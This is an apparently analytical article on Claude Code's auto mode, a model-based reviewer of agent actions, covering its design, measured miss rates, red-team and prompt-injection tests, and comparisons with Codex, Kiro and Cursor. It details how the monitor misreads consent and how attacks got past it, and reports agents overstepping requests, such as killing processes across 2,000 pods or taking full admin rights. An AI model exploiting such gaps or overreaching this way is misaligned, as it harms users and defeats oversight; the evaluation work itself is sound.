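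The harness can set aside a broad rule only if it recognizes the rule as broad, and Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation, versions before 2.1.236 left rules for Monitor in force. Monitor runs commands through the shell, so a rule allowing the whole tool let those commands run without review.

The second tier consists of edits to files inside the project, which also skip the reviewer. Anthropic reasons that routine edits shouldn't have to wait, and that the user can inspect them later through version control. However, unwanted file writes were the most common kind of accident in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and version control can restore only what the user had already committed. Edits to a few protected locations, including Claude Code's own configuration, still go to the reviewer.

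The third tier is everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

When an agent fixes a failing test, reading the test belongs to the first tier and editing the code to the second. Running the tests, installing a library, committing and pushing go to the reviewer. But if the user has saved an allow rule for `npm test`, the harness sends neither the edit to a test file nor the test run for review, so a new test that empties the wrong folder would run unchecked. Anthropic's `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands during auto mode, but the user then has to wait for a review of commands that those rules would have let run immediately.

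### The scan of incoming text

Auto mode also checks what the agent reads. Before a file, web page or command output reaches the agent, a separate program on Anthropic's servers scans it for signs of prompt injection. If the program finds any, it adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request.

The scan doesn't remove the suspicious text, so the agent could still follow it. The attack would then succeed only if the reviewer also approved the action the agent proposed. Anthropic argues that getting past both checks is much harder than getting past one, because the reviewer never receives the planted text.

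### A fast filter, then reasoning

The reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, works in two stages. In the first, a model decides whether the harness should block the action, answering only yes or no. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.

If the first stage flags an action, the second stage gives the model the same material but replaces the final instruction with one to reason carefully before deciding. The harness blocks the action only if the second stage flags it too. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed. The second stage also takes less computation than a fresh review, because the system can reuse most of its earlier processing.

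The model's instructions combine a fixed text with three lists that users can change: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. In March, the default block list had more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on untrusted code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

Under the fixed text, the model should judge an action by what it would do rather than by how the command is written. It should treat several commands joined on one line as a single action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should assess the script's contents. This addresses the main weakness of denylists, because a model that recognizes a command's effect can reject it even if nobody thought to list it.

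Unlike a written rule, a model may give different answers to the same text. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five systems for controlling agents, including auto mode, on tool calls that a task did or didn't need. They report that the share of unneeded calls a system allows, weighted by possible harm, can change with the model making the decisions, and even when they repeat the same questions.

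### What the reviewer doesn't see

In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed all the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a shared resource might write that it definitely owns the resource, or that the user implicitly approved the deletion. Withholding them could also help against a misaligned model that hides its reasons, since the harness can still block the resulting harmful action.

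Anthropic withholds tool results from the reviewer mainly because outsiders can plant instructions in them. The reviewer rarely needs these results. For example, if the agent tries to upload passwords and the user never requested the upload, the reviewer can reject it without reading the file that prompted it.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where the agent got its facts. If the agent proposes cancelling "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback to resist prompt injection.

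Anthropic also tried changing how much of the session the reviewer sees. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its actions favourably. The reviewer caught the largest number of dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested, because it could no longer see the requests.

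According to Anthropic, by September 2026 the reviewer also received the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and no longer received read-only lookups such as file searches. A team's standing instruction in that file, such as never to force-push (overwrite the shared history), therefore reaches the reviewer as well as the agent. But the file is an exception to the policy of withholding file contents, and the user may not have written it.

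### How the reviewer reads authorization

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete remote branches. Under auto mode, the reviewer would decide whether the user had authorized the deletion. It would receive the request and the command, but not the list of branches that the agent had looked up.

The reviewer first looks for a block rule that applies, and finds one because deleting the branches is destructive and irreversible. It then looks for an exception, but the default exceptions in March were narrow and none covered this deletion. Finally, it considers what the user meant. The user didn't specify which branches are old or whether to include those on the shared server, so the reviewer blocks the command.

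In general, the user's request sets the limits, and anything the agent decides to do on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. The reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction to start fixing.

A user can authorize a risky action by describing it directly and specifically. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. By the same standard, a request to delete three named branches from the shared server should authorize their deletion.

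Users can also withdraw permission. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that its rules would normally allow, until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition the user set has been met. Unlike a deny rule, the restriction exists only in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

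Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or an installed skill calls for them. This saves the user time, but it makes the reviewer's interpretation more important when a request is vague, since a question would often have settled what the user meant.

Authorization becomes harder to judge when the agent delegates part of a task to another agent, known as a subagent. The first agent's instructions to the subagent appear where the user's messages would normally be, so whatever they request looks authorized. The March post describes a check on these instructions before the subagent starts, but according to the later documentation, versions before 2.1.178 didn't do this. They reviewed the subagent's actions as it worked and its full history at the end. If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to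 the subagent's results but still returns them.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. It used 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work to measure false positives, or harmless actions blocked. It used the other two sets to measure false negatives, or dangerous actions let through. One contained the 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions, and the other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

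Anthropic published the results as percentages. The table converts them into approximate counts and treats all 10,000 ordinary actions as harmless.

| What the test counted | Total | Errors after the first stage | Errors after both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Overeager actions let through | 52 | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| Artificial data leaks let through | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

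The figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false positives but can't reduce false negatives. On these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it, about 11% of the overeager ones and about 4% of the data leaks. Without it, the reviewer would have blocked roughly one ordinary action in twelve, which would make long tasks very difficult. But it also released more than half of the overeager actions that got through.

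The reviewer's 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 overeager actions. If these were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic also drew the sample from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. It tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions and used an overeagerness test set to decide what the reviewer should see. A system usually does somewhat better on examples that guided its design than on new ones, so the true rate could be higher than 17%.

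The data-leak test has a much smaller sampling error, about 1.5 percentage points either way. But its examples are artificial, and an agent that leaks data by accident would have little reason to disguise the leak. The 5.7% figure may therefore apply more to deliberate attacks than to ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 ordinary actions included file reads and project edits, which skip the reviewer. If they did, the reviewer blocked more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it received.

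When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would block about 8 of them and let 2 run. It would also block 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

This makes the number of blocks a poor measure of how much harm the reviewer prevents. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, and called this evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". But if errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would give a session with 26 harmless actions about a 10% chance of a mistaken block, so mistaken blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure.

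### Why most misses were about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer model identified the action as dangerous, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one kind of error, the reviewer took the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a shared project) as permission to force-push. In another, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Both errors resemble the problem with "don't ask again".

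This pattern makes sense for overeager actions, because the user has nearly always asked for something related, and the hard part is deciding how much that request covers. The approving model can often recognize danger from the command itself, but to judge consent it has to interpret a few informal words.

The reviewer can also correctly judge an action dangerous and still approve it, because it wrongly concludes that the user authorized it. A request that covers an action should lift the block on it, since users couldn't otherwise authorize anything risky. But if the reviewer reads a request too broadly, it lifts a block that should have stayed.

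Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and it doesn't give details. A stricter standard would probably make the reviewer block actions the user had asked for, as it did when it couldn't see the user's messages.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent keeps working. The harness returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.208 the agent in most sessions has received only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. It may have to guess what was wrong.

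The user can see a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. Approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode. Any action the reviewer allows resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total.

Random errors would rarely trigger either limit. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. Repeated blocks more often have a common cause, which Anthropic says is usually that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. By default, the reviewer trusts only the current project and the remote repositories already connected to that project. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* noted at launch that a company's other repositories and cloud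 storage count as external until an administrator lists them as trusted.

Nobody can answer a prompt in an unattended run, so in March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By September, it refused the action and let the agent continue. This keeps one obstacle from ending an overnight job, but it also lets a misbehaving agent continue where it would previously have had to stop.

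### Changes since March

Anthropic has since added a category of hard denies, which the user can't authorize in conversation, so a vague request can no longer pass for consent to these actions. The August announcement uses leaking data as the main example. Someone who wants to send code or passwords to an outside service has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The configuration guide lists data leaks as the only built-in hard deny, though users and organizations can add their own.

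Most other block rules are now "soft", meaning an exception or an explicit request can override them. An organization can add soft rules for its staff, but a developer's exceptions can override those too. For actions that must always be blocked, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings the organization controls.

Several newer rules also specify what the user has to mention. Since version 2.1.203, for example, the agent can't commit or push material from a file marked as sensitive unless the user has named both the source and the destination. Rules like this leave less room for error in judging consent, although a model still has to interpret them.

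Other changes give the reviewer facts it used to lack. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks whether the repository contains any and gives the reviewer the result. The reviewer can then distinguish a harmless reset from one that would erase uncommitted work. Because the harness supplies this information, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account or read unfiltered tool results.

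Anthropic added much of this information after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system in tests. The share of Apollo's attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The reviewer also considers where the agent is sending data. In August, Anthropic said that auto mode checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. But according to the configuration guide, the reviewer treats a repository as private unless its address suggests otherwise or evidence in the conversation shows that it is public. The reviewer never receives the results of visibility checks that the agent runs, so those results don't count as evidence.

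Some rules have become more permissive. In March, the reviewer blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed pushes to almost any branch of the current repository, while checking whether the change would expose secrets or sensitive data.

The reviewer's model has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Sonnet 5 by September. The March error rates therefore apply to an older model with older rules, and the August announcement doesn't report a new test on the 52 overeager actions.

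### How Codex and Kiro differ

The reviewers in Codex and Kiro receive different actions from auto mode's, and Kiro's can also answer that it isn't sure.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Kiro's "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | Most actions that no rule settles, except reads and project edits | Mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that no rule covers |
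| Possible answers | Allow or block | Approve or deny | Approve, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Asks the user after 3 steps in a row with a block |

Codex relies first on its sandbox, and a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

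Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones. For example, if the agent deletes the wrong file in a project folder it is allowed to change, the deletion isn't reviewed. Claude Code would normally send a shell command that deleted the file to its reviewer.

OpenAI also shows its reviewer more than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. A Codex reviewer could therefore check whether "job abc123" appeared in a list of the user's jobs. But it also reads text that an outsider may have written and explanations that the agent may have got wrong, both of which Anthropic deliberately withholds.

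The published results don't show which choice is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported. But Anthropic used real actions and OpenAI generated its examples, and either set could have been harder. Auto-review also denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send out data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test included other attacks, such as deleting or altering data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious, but acknowledge that people and automated tests found ways to mislead the reviewer.

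After a denial in Codex, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by early August, so some of these details may have changed.

Kiro's "Approve for me", announced in November 2026, keeps the user's allow, ask and deny rules and reviews any action they don't cover. According to Giri and Raina, in one week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 7,000 of every 10,000 actions and the reviewer received the other 3,000. Roughly 60 of those reviews led to a prompt and fewer than 30 to a block. The median review took less than a second.

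A reviewer that can ask the user doesn't have to guess when a request is ambiguous. If the request is "clean up old branches", it could ask the user instead of allowing the deletion or blocking one the user wanted. The prompt helps only if the user reads it more carefully than Anthropic's paid testers read theirs, but a user who sees 60 prompts instead of several hundred may read them more carefully.

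Giri and Raina show how rarely Kiro's reviewer prompts the user, but they don't report how many dangerous actions it approved or how many harmless ones it blocked, so their figures don't measure how accurate its decisions are.

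## Is the model a safer reviewer than the user?

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it wrote that the mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and wrote that the mode had "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested.

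### Careful users and average users

The March post compared auto mode with someone who reads every command, while the August tests measured whether it is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Auto mode could be safer than the average user but less safe than a careful one, so the August claim doesn't contradict the March warning.

In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. As of November, its documentation also tells users not to treat auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

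Based on the experiment with paid testers, a user would need to refuse roughly nine in ten of the planted commands to match auto mode. Some developers may manage that during a short session on a system they know. But the testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so even a careful user may be no better than average later in the day.

The published results don't fully support the phrase "every measure". Only two of the tests, the tester experiment and a study of real sessions, compare auto mode with people. The two outside tests, by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, had no manual review for comparison, and the announcement gives no figures for Anthropic's internal red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own system).

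### Harm in real sessions

The study of real sessions covers work in which mistakes had consequences, which the tester experiment could not. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could set aside harm the user had requested.

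Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. An example with invented session counts shows why this matters.

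| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Here auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but is slightly more dangerous overall, because the safety systems flagged its sessions three times as often. The published comparison is fair in this respect if the systems flagged both modes at similar rates. Auto mode's published advantage would disappear if they flagged its sessions about 2.6 times as often as the other mode's.

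Users also chose their own mode in those months, some of them according to the risk. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto. When he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand, much as Anthropic advises. If many people do this, manual sessions involve production systems more often than auto-mode sessions do, and they would contain more production-level harm even if the model and the user were equally good reviewers.

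However, a session in auto mode may contain more actions that could go wrong. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

It's also unclear whether a person saw the harmful commands in the "manual" sessions. Many users had broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it excluded manual sessions that used them. If it didn't, part of the gap comes from commands that nobody reviewed. The gap would still be a reason to prefer auto mode, but it would be weak evidence that a model judges commands better than a person does.

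The grading may also have favoured auto mode. A grading model could mistake a vague request for consent, as the reviewer often did in March. It would then count the action as one the user had requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgment.

It also doesn't give the number of sessions. If each group had 200 flagged sessions, the gap would be between about 13 sessions in one group and 5 in the other, which could be chance. With 2,000 in each group, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

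Anthropic could solve most of these problems by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions. The reviewer may be preventing serious harm, but the present figures could also result from careful people keeping their riskiest work in Manual mode.

### Apollo's attacks

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode would block them. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. After Anthropic changed the reviewer, Apollo tested it again and included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

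Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, it would now catch 6 of those 12 and miss about 2 of the other 88, leaving about 8 misses. Much of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

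A reviewer can catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the changed reviewer blocked, so it's hard to say how much the improvement disrupted users' work.

The 7% also isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic points out that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate for ordinary work isn't necessarily lower, though, because well-meant overreach can be harder to recognize than an attack. In the March tests, the reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of artificial data leaks.

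Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot but gives no miss rates, so the numbers come only from Anthropic. It lists problems that developers of such reviewers face, including how to define user authorization and whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Apollo sells its own monitoring product and is looking for more customers for this kind of test.

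### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. It had 72 scenarios in which planted text was meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic didn't have access to the scenarios. Trajectory ran each one ten times, so the counts below are based on an assumed 720 attempts per model in each mode.

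| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded | Approximate count |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | `bypassPermissions` | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if these were the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

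Auto mode's perfect score is weak evidence of how well its reviewer works. The Claude models resisted all but about two attacks without any reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The result mostly measures how well the models themselves resist planted instructions.

The test is better evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work. About 95 fewer attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with Auto-review than with Full Access, a reduction of more than two thirds. The reviewer may not account for all of that reduction, because Full Access also turns off Codex's sandbox.

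To measure what auto mode adds, Trajectory would need an agent that often falls for the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 would be a natural choice, since the attacks were optimized against it, but the published results don't include it.

Some attacks could also still succeed, even though none did in this test. Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, auto mode could still be vulnerable to about 4% of possible attacks. A real attacker could tailor an attack to the current model and reviewer, which this test didn't try.

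Anthropic notes that Trajectory tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July, and that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. It adds that both agents used a browser tool Trajectory had built, so the test left out the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models rather than of all the safeguards a user might have. That is sensible, but it weakens the test as an argument for auto mode.

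### Three actions blocked at Anthropic

Anthropic's announcement also describes three actions that auto mode blocked during the company's own work:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
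- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

These are serious mistakes. The second happened late in a long session, when a person answering prompts would probably have been least attentive. In the third, a model reviewer detected that an action went far beyond the request, which an allow rule can't do.

But they are anecdotes that Anthropic selected. The announcement doesn't describe any harmful actions that the reviewer approved during the same period, and nobody knows whether the employees would have refused these three. An upload to a public site, for example, might have stood out to anyone who read the prompt.

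### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test from April 2026, before Anthropic made the August changes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The researchers varied how vague each request was and filled the simulated systems with similar items that the user hadn't authorized the agent to touch. For instance, a request might cover the user's job for one ticket, while a job with nearly the same name belonged to another ticket.

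The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them run (81%). Of these 115, 51 were edits to project files, which never go to the reviewer. The reviewer received the other 91 unsafe actions and approved 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it received (32%).

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be hard to judge. Some of the failures also depend on the simulation, which stored each system's state in files inside the project folder, something real clusters rarely do. When the usual command was missing, the agent could therefore "cancel" a job by editing a text file.

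The 70% is harder to dismiss, and the reviewer's design may partly explain it. The reviewer doesn't see the results of the agent's lookups, so it may be unable to tell which of two similar jobs belongs to the user, something the user often knows. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better, but a careful user should have the largest advantage on requests like these.

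The reviewer still helped slightly. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no reviewer, a difference of about four tasks. Some of the benefit of blocking unsafe actions was lost because the reviewer also blocked safe ones.

There is little independent evidence on the version of the reviewer in use since August. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an academic comparison from October, included auto mode but replaced Anthropic's reviewing model with one from OpenAI.

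### A reviewer or a boundary

Simon Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts, but in August he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He described a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper package before running the tests, but the package steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. A person would also struggle to catch it, because the permission prompt would show what looks like an ordinary setup command.

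Later that month, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said got malicious code past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, by the same account, auto mode then blocked the agent's attempt to stop that code. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent never followed planted instructions. Trajectory's scenarios all relied on planted instructions, so they don't measure resistance to this kind of attack.

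Willison and Rehberger disagree with Anthropic about whether a model reviewer is enough without a sandbox. They conclude that anyone who might attract an attacker should run agents in a sandbox, with limited network access and no login keys the agent can reach. Anthropic also recommends sandboxes, but as an extra. In September, it listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None" and said that a sandbox or container "adds defense in depth".

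Willison distinguishes a check that usually works from a limit that doesn't depend on judgment. When auto mode first appeared, he already doubted protection that relies on AI, because its decisions can vary. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through and then use it against many people. Lowering the miss rate from 12% to 7% means the attacker may need more attempts, but can still succeed. A sandbox that can't connect to unknown servers stops the upload however reasonable the command looks, unless the sandbox has a flaw.

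As with denylists, this argument is much weaker for accidents, where a reviewer that stops most mistakes can prevent much of the damage.

Boundaries also have drawbacks, which is partly why Anthropic built auto mode. In March it called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't help much when the task requires dangerous access. An agent that manages a cluster has to reach the cluster, and a sandbox that permits this will let it stop thousands of jobs as readily as one. An organization could give the agent credentials that work only on the agent's own jobs. That would also be a hard boundary, but someone has to set it up for every system the agent uses.

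### Who answers for an action nobody approved?

A permission prompt at least identifies a person who agreed to the action. In auto mode, an action can cause damage before anyone has seen it. Kunsman says "you're still responsible for what happens", so he reviews his most sensitive work himself.

Other customers Vorwerck interviewed made exceptions that have less to do with damage. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't want Claude to act for him when he communicates with another person. Even if a reviewer correctly judges such a message harmless, the person whose name is on it might still want to read it first. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but their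 reservations are informative because they're enthusiastic about auto mode.

Holding the user responsible is easiest to defend when the user deliberately chose auto mode and knew its limits. It is harder to defend when the reviewer misreads the user's request, as when Anthropic's model treated the vague "clean up the PR" as consent. Anthropic supplies the reviewer and its default rules but leaves users to decide which work is too sensitive for auto mode. Its August announcement doesn't address who should bear the loss when the reviewer wrongly approves an action.

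Manual approval doesn't fully settle who is responsible for an action. A user who clicks "Yes" by reflex has formally accepted the action, but may have exercised no more judgment than a user in auto mode.

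## How do default settings shape what users authorize?

A user who never opens the settings works in the permission mode the vendor picked. The table shows this default for four coding agents. The month beside each name is when the vendor described the setting.

| Agent | Starting mode | What runs without a prompt | How a user skips all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (December 2026) | Auto mode, in the terminal and VS Code | Most actions, unless a rule or the model reviewer stops them | `bypassPermissions` |
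| Codex (June 2026) | Auto preset | Edits and commands inside a sandbox confined to the project | `--yolo` |
| Cursor (May 2026) | Auto-review | Allowlisted commands, commands that can run in the sandbox, and other actions the reviewer approves | Run Everything |
| Kiro (November 2026) | Approval prompts, with model review off | Actions that a rule allows; many others bring up a prompt | `--trust-all-tools` |

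Claude Code also used permission prompts by default until August 2026, and Anthropic's documentation of the change shows how a vendor moves users from one default to another.

### How Claude Code's default changed

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, new sessions still required approval for every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic called "purposefully conservative". Auto mode was then a research preview for the Team plan, and developers had to enable it before they could select it. According to Anthropic, it reached the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. Two weeks later, people who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry could opt in (Anthropic, 2026).

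Until 14 August, people used auto mode only if they or their organization had chosen it. That day, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic later announced that most Claude apps on those plans would make the same change in the last week of October.

Anthropic took longer to switch enterprise customers to auto mode. In August, it planned to switch them and its cloud partners' customers within about a month, but on 23 September it still listed Manual as their starting mode. By 2 December, Anthropic described auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283, with no restriction by plan. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) had reported in November that it was the default on every plan. A company that hasn't updated may still have the old default without having decided to keep it.

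Scripted runs follow separate rules. In September, they all started in Manual mode unless someone specified another mode. On 16 October, Anthropic changed them to start in Manual mode on third-party cloud providers, on fresh installations and when telemetry is off. This suggests that other scripted runs were by then starting in auto mode.

### Whom Anthropic moved, asked or left alone

On the Pro, Max and Team plans, the effect of the August change depended on what the user had saved, according to Anthropic.

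| Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|
| The user had saved no starting mode | New sessions began in auto mode, with a notice |
| The user's personal settings named another mode | Sessions kept starting in that mode, and Claude Code asked once whether to switch |
| A project or an administrator had set the mode | No change for those sessions |
| The user named a mode each time they started the program | No change |

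Anthropic therefore switched people without asking only if they had never saved a preference. Some of these people had probably never thought about permission modes. Others may have liked Manual mode but had no reason to save a setting they already had, so their settings files would look the same.

The one-time question also went to users who had saved `bypassPermissions`, for whom auto mode would be stricter. But a mode the user specifies at startup overrides the saved settings and the built-in default, so someone who regularly starts Claude Code with the skip-permissions option would have seen no change.

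In a terminal, the notice appeared once, at the top of the user's first session in auto mode. In VS Code it stayed until the user dismissed it.

A saved preference for auto mode doesn't always mean the user chose it. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists fixes for two faults in the offer to make auto mode the default. Users could accept the offer by accident if they pressed Enter an extra time at the end of setup, or if they pressed Enter while typing a message with the offer on the screen.

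### What an administrator can control

An administrator can choose the starting mode for a whole organization, but employees can still switch to auto mode during a session. To prevent that, the administrator has to remove auto mode with a separate setting, `disableAutoMode`. Since version 2.1.251, this setting also takes running sessions out of auto mode once it reaches them. In earlier versions, according to Anthropic, those sessions stayed in auto mode until they ended.

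Skip-permissions mode has separate controls. In the desktop app, an organization's policy determines whether people on Team and Enterprise plans can use it, while Pro and Max users can enable it themselves. Cloud sessions don't offer it. A project's settings file can't start a session in this mode, which protects a developer who downloads a stranger's repository.

Some limits apply in every mode. Deny rules are one example. Another is a setting Anthropic added on 30 October that stops the built-in editing tools from writing outside the working directories. An organization worried about employees changing modes can rely on such limits without controlling every choice of mode.

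Administrators can also loosen the default. Garner Health made auto mode the starting mode for all 550 employees. Since 31 October, settings that Team and Enterprise administrators distribute through Anthropic's servers have taken effect without requiring the developer's approval.

An administrator who distrusts the model reviewer might remove auto mode but leave `bypassPermissions` available. That could backfire, because a developer tired of prompts would then have only the more dangerous way to avoid them.

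### Why Kiro's default works differently

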